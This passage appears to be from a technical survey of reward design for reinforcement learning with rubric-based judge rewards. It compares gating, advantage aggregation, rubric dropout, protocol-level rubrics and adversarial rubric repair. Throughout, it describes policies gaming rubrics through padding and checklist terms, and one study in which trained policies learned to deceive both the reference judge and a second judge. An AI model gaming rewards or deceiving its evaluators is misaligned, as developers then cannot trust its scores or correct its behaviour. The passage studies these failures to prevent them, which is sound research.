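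The gated run shows how requiring a correct answer can limit excessive length. The rubric encouraged longer reasoning, and around step 120 many responses hit the 32,000-token limit before giving an answer. These responses received no reward, and the policy went back to shorter ones for a while. Like a small weight, a gate works best against gaming that makes the policy answer fewer questions correctly.

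In *H2R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) report a larger effect of gating, on far less data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 105 multi-part problems, with a judge scoring the reasoning from 1 to 5. Of the 46 problems not used for training, the model solved 21 (45.65%) when wrong answers had earned nothing in training, 19 (41.30%) when they had earned reduced credit for their reasoning, and 18 (39.13%) when they had earned full credit for it. The largest difference is three problems, which is weak evidence for any design. Without a gate, 34.2% of wrong responses had a reasoning score of at least 3, which shows how often failed attempts would get credit for their reasoning.

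### A limit instead of a gate

In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) object that a gate discards useful differences between failed responses. They let every response keep some auxiliary credit but prevent it from overriding the main reward. Their method and Process-Aware Policy Optimization are both abbreviated PAPO, but they have little in common.

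The method first computes a separate advantage from each reward. Let *A*ₘ be the main advantage, *A*ᵤ the auxiliary one and *α* the auxiliary weight. The fused advantage is

$$A = \begin{cases} A_m + \alpha A_u & \text{if } A_m A_u \ge 0 \\[4pt] A_m\left(1 - \tanh\dfrac{\alpha |A_u|}{|A_m|}\right) & \text{if } A_m A_u < 0 \end{cases}$$

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so when the two advantages disagree, the auxiliary one can shrink the main one almost to nothing but can't reverse its sign. With *α* = 1, the four responses get 0.24, 2, −2 and −0.24. The right answer without the flourish stays above the wrong answer with it, whereas plain separate advantages gave both 0.

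Yuan and colleagues prove that a response with a positive main advantage always ranks above one with a negative main advantage, even after the method centres and rescales the group's fused advantages. If the main reward only marks answers right or wrong, every right answer therefore ranks above every wrong one in a group that has both.

The proposition doesn't cover tied groups, where the main advantage is zero and the fused advantage depends only on the auxiliary reward. It also lets the auxiliary reward determine the order among right answers, and it doesn't guarantee that their advantages are positive. In the earlier group with three right answers, where only A lacked the flourish, A's fused advantage is 0.003. Centring changes this to −0.29, which is worse than the −0.12 from an ordinary mixed reward. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that signs can change and attribute this to a shift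 in the common reference point. But the auxiliary reward caused that shift, and the update still makes A less likely.

They tested the method on mathematics with Qwen3-8B, using a reward for staying within 8,000 tokens as the auxiliary.

| Training | Accuracy, six tests | Responses within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 56.7% |
| GRPO on the sum | 51.0 | 81.2% |
| GDPO | 50.9 | 77.6% |
| Priority-preserving aggregation | 59.9 | 87.6% |

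The results in the table come from one response per problem, generated without random sampling. With sampling, the method kept its lead over GRPO in accuracy (60.0% against 52.5%) but stayed within the limit less often (89.9% against 96.9%). Most of the lead comes from the two AIME tests, which have 30 problems each. With sampling, the lead was only 1.3 points on MATH-500 and 1.5 on OlympiadBench. On a test of tool use, accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.9% with the same number of tool calls.

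These results show that the rule can protect accuracy from pressure towards short responses. Yuan and colleagues describe GDPO as a gating method but ran it as ordinary separate normalisation, so the results don't compare the rule with a gate. The auxiliary rewards were length, tool calls and, in a separate safety experiment, a learned helpfulness score, so the experiments didn't test rubric items.

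### Sound steps in failed attempts

The objection about lost credit is strongest for hard problems. In the sample from Xie and colleagues, about half of the steps in wrong solutions were correct, and a gate gives no credit for any of them. When every answer in a group is wrong, the gate leaves no signal. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that all the answers were wrong for 42% to 46% of the prompts in a standard mathematics set before training, and for 79% to 83% in a harder set.

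Their solution reverses the usual gate by counting process scores only when all the answers in a group are wrong. In that case, a process reward model scores each step, and a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The training code normalises this credit over all the steps in the group. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, only the answer counts.

With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 27.8% over six tests, compared with 24.8% when only the answer was rewarded and 21.7% when process scores were used in every group with no answer reward. More than two thirds of the gain over rewarding only the answer came from AMC, a small test. With 7 billion parameters, the average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%.

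Agrawal and colleagues also prove that a policy gains nothing from a habit that shifts or rescales every process score in a group equally. That is true of any normalised score, and it doesn't help against a flourish that appears in only some responses. In a group of wrong answers, such a flourish can determine which ones the update reinforces. On their hardest prompts, a second process reward model gave the trained policy's reasoning a score of 0.142, against 0.033 for a policy trained on process scores alone. Both policies still answered fewer than 2% of those prompts correctly, so better-looking steps had not yet led to more right answers.

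The choice of gate therefore determines where adding a flourish can increase a response's advantage. The table gives this increase for groups of four in which two responses have the flourish. The auxiliary weight is 1 wherever the advantages are computed separately, and each response counts as one step.

| Design | All wrong | Half right: added to a right answer | Half right: added to a wrong answer | All right |
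|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reward, no gate | 2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 2 |
| Credit added only to right answers | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 2 |
| Process-Aware Policy Optimization | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Priority-preserving aggregation | 2 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2 |
| Process scores only when all are wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CONCUR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Developers have reason to prefer the reversed gate if they trust the judge to assess failed attempts but expect padding in successful ones. The ordinary gate is safer if the judge often overrates plausible but wrong reasoning, as the high scores for failed attempts in *H2R* suggest.

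### When the answer check is itself a judge

A correctness gate protects against gaming only if the policy can't fool the check that decides whether an answer is right. Lin and colleagues used a language model for that check instead of a program. Tu and colleagues did too, because most of their final questions ask for a proof. They note that a policy can copy the statement it is supposed to prove and surround it with invalid steps.

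Suppose the check wrongly accepts D in the four-response example. D then receives 1 for its answer and 0.4 for its flourish, the same as B. Its advantage rises from −0.97 to 0.79, while the plain right answer's advantage falls from 0.65 to 0.09. An error in the check therefore gives a wrong answer the main reward and also makes it eligible for the rubric credit.

Tu and colleagues gave their judge a complete reference proof for each problem and had two other models regrade the test responses. Their accuracy figures differed slightly, but all the graders ranked the training conditions, which used different hints, in the same order. This agreement supports the reported comparison, though it doesn't show how often the answer check was wrong during training. Using different judges for the answer check and the rubric would at least make it less likely that one trick fools both.

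When the main reward is graded rather than pass/fail, the developer also has to decide what counts as success. In the writing tasks of Leng and colleagues, a response passed if it met at least half of its weighted criteria, and a failing response could not earn more auxiliary credit than its main score. Among passing responses, a weaker text could still outscore a better one by being shorter. CONCUR's rule against such reversals raised writing scores by at least 4.5 points on every model, as measured by the judge used in training. Scores from a second judge, from another model family, also improved over GDPO, but by less.

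## When the rubric is the only reward

Separate advantages and gates both rely on a main reward that the policy can't easily game. Medical advice and most writing have no such reward, because no program can tell whether a response succeeded. Splitting the rubric items into "main" and "auxiliary" halves and computing an advantage for each wouldn't help, because the same judge would score both halves and the policy could game the main items as easily as the others. If the training code only subtracts means, the two advantages would just add up to the advantage computed from the whole rubric.

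Developers can instead change how verdicts combine into a reward, which items count at each step, how the items are worded, or which judge scores them.

### Adding up items rewards coverage

A weighted sum gives an item the same credit however hard it is to satisfy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming something from the checklist without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. An answer could therefore omit its most important advice, mention one more checklist term and score higher.

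The paper then trained Qwen3-4B on a medical rubric reward and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. *Coverage* is the score on criteria written for the specific case, the kind of score that training raises. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. The trained policy replied to "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

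*Eat Your Precision* (2026) compares a rubric-only reward to recall, which measures how much of the required content is present and ignores everything else in the answer. It proposes adding a reward for precision, so that irrelevant material lowers the total reward.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps the content of the items and changes how they combine. Before training, a language model sorts the 20 to 30 items of a rubric into two to five *dimensions*, which follow the phases of a clinical protocol (for example, ruling out emergencies, tests, and next steps). A dimension earns credit only if the response satisfies all of its items. Let *q* be 1 if the response complies with an item and 0 otherwise, and let *W* be the total weight of the items in a dimension. The reward is

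$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Suppose a dimension has three items, each with a weight of 1. The policy meets two easy ones 90% of the time but makes the right triage decision only 20% of the time. If the reward is the sum of the weights of the items met, a gain of one percentage point on any item raises the expected reward by the same amount. If the policy instead earns the full 3 only when it meets all three items, and the verdicts are independent, a one-point gain on the triage decision raises the expected reward by 3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 2.43, times as much as under the sum, and a one-point gain on an easy item raises it by 3 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.54, times as much.

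Each dimension also has a *failure clause*, which cancels the credit for that dimension if the response does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. The original items have no such clause, so a response could recommend a needless high-risk test without losing credit.

The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter policy. Each trained version is an average over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
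|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, critical items count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, strong penalty for drifting from the untrained model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same items, grouped into dimensions | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Protocol-level rubrics recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points without reducing coverage. Larger weights and shorter answers recovered almost none of them, and the drift penalty restored appropriateness mainly by preventing the policy from learning. In the 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness rose from 29.5 under the sum to 45.8.

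But the single overall score, which Gunjal and colleagues had already tried as implicit aggregation, did just as well. It reached 47.6 with an 8-billion-parameter model. In medicine, then, most of the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each item separately, and a developer could get it without writing any dimensions. The new rubrics had a clearer advantage in science, where they raised appropriateness by 7.5 points over the sum, while the alternatives raised it by at most 3.2. In writing, even the plain sum improved appropriateness, by 16 points.

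The new rubrics still add up the scores for each dimension, so more material can still earn more reward, and answers averaged 9,800 characters. The judge's task is also harder, because it has to decide whether several requirements hold at once. The most common judge error that Mahmoud and colleagues found was accepting an item when only some of its parts were present.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) offers a finer-grained alternative. It uses a graph of dependencies between rubric items to lower the credit for an item when the response misses its prerequisites. Both methods change what training rewards, and both produce an ordinary rubric score, so a developer who also has a main reward could compute a separate advantage from that score.

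### Dropping items at random

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the weighted sum but changes which items count at each step. The training code removes a random part of the rubric, usually 30% or 50% of the items, and always keeps at least three. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

All responses in a group must be scored on the same selection of rubric items. Suppose two responses both meet the first three of six items and miss the rest. If the code keeps the first three items for one response and the last three for the other, their scores are 1 and 0. The update would then reinforce the first response and discourage the second, although the judge gave both the same verdict on every item.

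Dropout doesn't remove the average gain from a gamed item. Let *w* be an item's weight and *δ* the difference between a response's verdict on that item and the group's average verdict. If the code drops each item with probability *f*, the response's lead *u* over the group mean, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, has

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k, \qquad \text{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

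Randomly dropping rubric items shrinks a response's average lead by the same factor whether the lead comes from gamed or honest items, but the noise depends on how many items contribute to it. Suppose one response leads by 1 on a single item, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten items. If each item is dropped half of the time, both leads average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and only 0.16 for the second. The paper suggests that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts that satisfy a single item, but it calls the explanation "motivating intuition", not an established mechanism. The caution is justified because the noise equally affects a lead from a single honest item, such as one for the correct dose of a drug.

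The next table shows scores from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on test questions outside the training data. Each score is an average over steps 400 to 600, when the policies trained without dropout were already getting worse.

| Policy and domain | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
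| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains from dropout are larger in science than in medicine, where they could be due to chance. The only setting that was repeated, the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout, scored 23.1 on its second run, about the same as without dropout. In the 8B medical runs, dropping 60% of the items did slightly worse than dropping none (27.7), perhaps because the remaining items no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

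Dropout mostly slows the decline after the peak. In medicine, the 8B policy's peak score was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half of the items dropped. In science, the peaks were 67.5 and 69.8. A developer who can regularly check the policy with a stronger judge could therefore get most of the benefit by stopping at the peak. Dropout is more useful to someone who can't tell when the peak has passed.

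The method also works less well when a rubric contains near-duplicate items, as rubrics often do. If three items reward the same thing, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and drops them together, which removes the shared signal half of the time. It beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of policy and domain. The 2.8-point gain was for the 4B medical policy, where Block Dropout had trailed by 1.1 points in an earlier pair of runs.

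With dropout, the same behaviours still earn reward over a whole run, but less regularly. Dropout also works with separate advantages, as long as every response in the group is scored on the same items. But separate normalisation would rescale the remaining items to full size, so dropout wouldn't reduce the rubric's overall influence relative to the answer.

### Repairing the rubric before training

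Grouping and dropout both assume that the rubric items are sound. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for rubrics written by language models in *ImpossibleRubrics*. Each task asks for a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. One asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19 outcomes, based on documents that report no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric with an item that gave full credit for "0.0%", as if missing evidence proved that the drug has no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no probability could be derived scored 36.

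In the full test, an attacker model read each rubric and wrote an answer to maximise its score. The rubric failed if that answer scored at least as high as an honest one and broke a list of rules about which claims the evidence allows. Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. On 45 tasks that Qin and colleagues selected as especially hard, the failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics written to follow the list of rules failed on none of those 45 tasks, so failure on them is avoidable. A general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate only from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5.

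The rates depend on which model checks the answers against the list. For the same 45 attacks, three checkers gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67%. Unlike the attacker, a policy in training can't read the rubric, so it has to find weaknesses by trial and error. The test therefore shows that generated rubrics have exploitable gaps, but not how often a policy would find them during training.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats the following steps for each prompt:

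1. An attacker model writes a response that tries to satisfy every item despite a serious defect.
2. The judge grades the response. If it gets full credit, a second model checks that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model rewrites the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The method accepts the new rubric only if the response now loses credit and a reviewer model finds the other valid items intact.

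The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, and the repaired one also checks the location. Because the response has to pass the actual judge, the loop can expose both missing items and wording that the judge misapplies.

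Yang and colleagues measured rubric quality by how often a rubric gave the better of two responses the higher score. Unrepaired rubrics did so 70.1% of the time, the best earlier method 74.0% and RubricArmor 77.1%. RubricArmor's rate fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a real response. The repaired rubrics had only slightly more items than the originals, so the gain didn't come from longer checklists.

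They then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts, using rubrics from different methods. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. With them, Qwen2.5-3B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. For Qwen3-4B, the lead over the best earlier method was only 0.3 points. The length adjustment makes it less likely that padding produced these gains. However, Yang and colleagues did not measure gaming during training, so the evidence that RubricArmor prevents it is indirect.

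RubricArmor changes what training rewards by editing only the rubric's text beforehand, so it works with separate advantages or any other training method. It can close only the gaps that the attacker finds and the second model recognises, and training a policy for hundreds of steps may expose others.

### Stronger judges

A stronger judge limited gaming in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, but a judge that performs well on a fixed set of responses can still fail once a policy trains against it.

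*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained small judges to reproduce the scores of a large reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and then trained policies on the small judges' scores. Every policy trained with a judge that scored without reasoning first eventually gamed it. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a non-reasoning judge rubrics written by the reference judge raised its agreement with the reference from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies still gamed it. A reasoning judge with lower agreement (85.9) produced policies that the reference judge rated highly, so agreement on fixed responses was a poor guide to how well a judge would work in training.

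But when the researchers read the highly rated responses, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the reference judge instead of doing the tasks well. The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 gave one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, a score of 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3. Policies based on two other models scored lower. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target the deception did not stop it.

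This weakens the evidence from a second judge, which studies of rubric training often use to check for gaming. A fall in the second judge's score is still good evidence that something has gone wrong, as in the tests of Rubric Dropout, but a rise is less reassuring because the policy may have learned something that fools both judges. Yang and colleagues also used Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge, where they gained only a few points. Nothing suggests deception, but reading the responses would be a stronger check than adding another judge.

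Replacing the judge changes which responses earn credit. A better judge would improve the rubric term under separate advantages too, but it can't add items missing from the rubric.

### Promoting one trusted item

If one item is much harder to game than the others, a developer could use it as the main reward and treat the rest of the rubric as auxiliary. In the bicarbonate rubric from the first section, the dose is a good candidate because a program can check the number against the correct dose. If the reward were gated on that item, a response with the wrong dose would earn nothing, however many other items it met.

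Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, do this for questions about images. Their rubrics mark some items as essential, and a response earns nothing if it fails one essential item or only partly meets two. Where an item has a definite value, such as a time or a position, a language model extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct answer, and a program compares the two. A judge scores the remaining items. Depending on the training data, average accuracy over 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than when the reward came from a program that checked only the final answer. The method makes several changes at once, so these figures don't show how much the rule about essential items contributed.

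A larger weight is no substitute for a gate, as the tripled weights in the medical experiments showed.

Another test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* illustrates that a gate needs much more accurate verdicts than an ordinary item. The paper added one fixed item to every rubric to check whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the plain sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with protocol-level rubrics, without reducing coverage. Given these gains, the item seems worth turning into a gate.

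Its verdicts were poor, however. The training judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on this item, and a stronger judge found 52.0% of a sample of those failures unjustified. Adding rubric terms to the answers raised the failure rate to 81.7%, but deleting the sentence with the key advice raised it only to 57.1%. The item worked mainly as a crude penalty for extra material, which is useful when it is one item among many. As a gate, it would have wrongly removed all reward from about 28% of the untrained model's answers and passed nearly as many answers without their key advice as with it.

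*CARE* (2026) uses items as vetoes, setting the whole rubric reward to zero if a response breaks any of a set of rules against known tricks. The paper says this makes hacking "categorically unprofitable", but that holds only for tricks that a rule describes and the judge detects.

Even an accurate item stops helping once every response in a group meets it, because all the responses then get the same score on it. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only prompts on which at least one of eight trial responses had failed an essential item. When some responses in a group pass the trusted item and others fail it, the developer can also compute a separate advantage from that item and keep the weight on the rest of the rubric below the 1/(*G* − 1) limit derived earlier.

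The item also has to capture most of what makes a response good. An item that checks a drug dose plausibly does, but creative writing rarely has a comparable item. A program can count the lines of a sonnet, but bad sonnets also have fourteen lines, so a gate on the line count would leave nearly all of the ranking to the judge.
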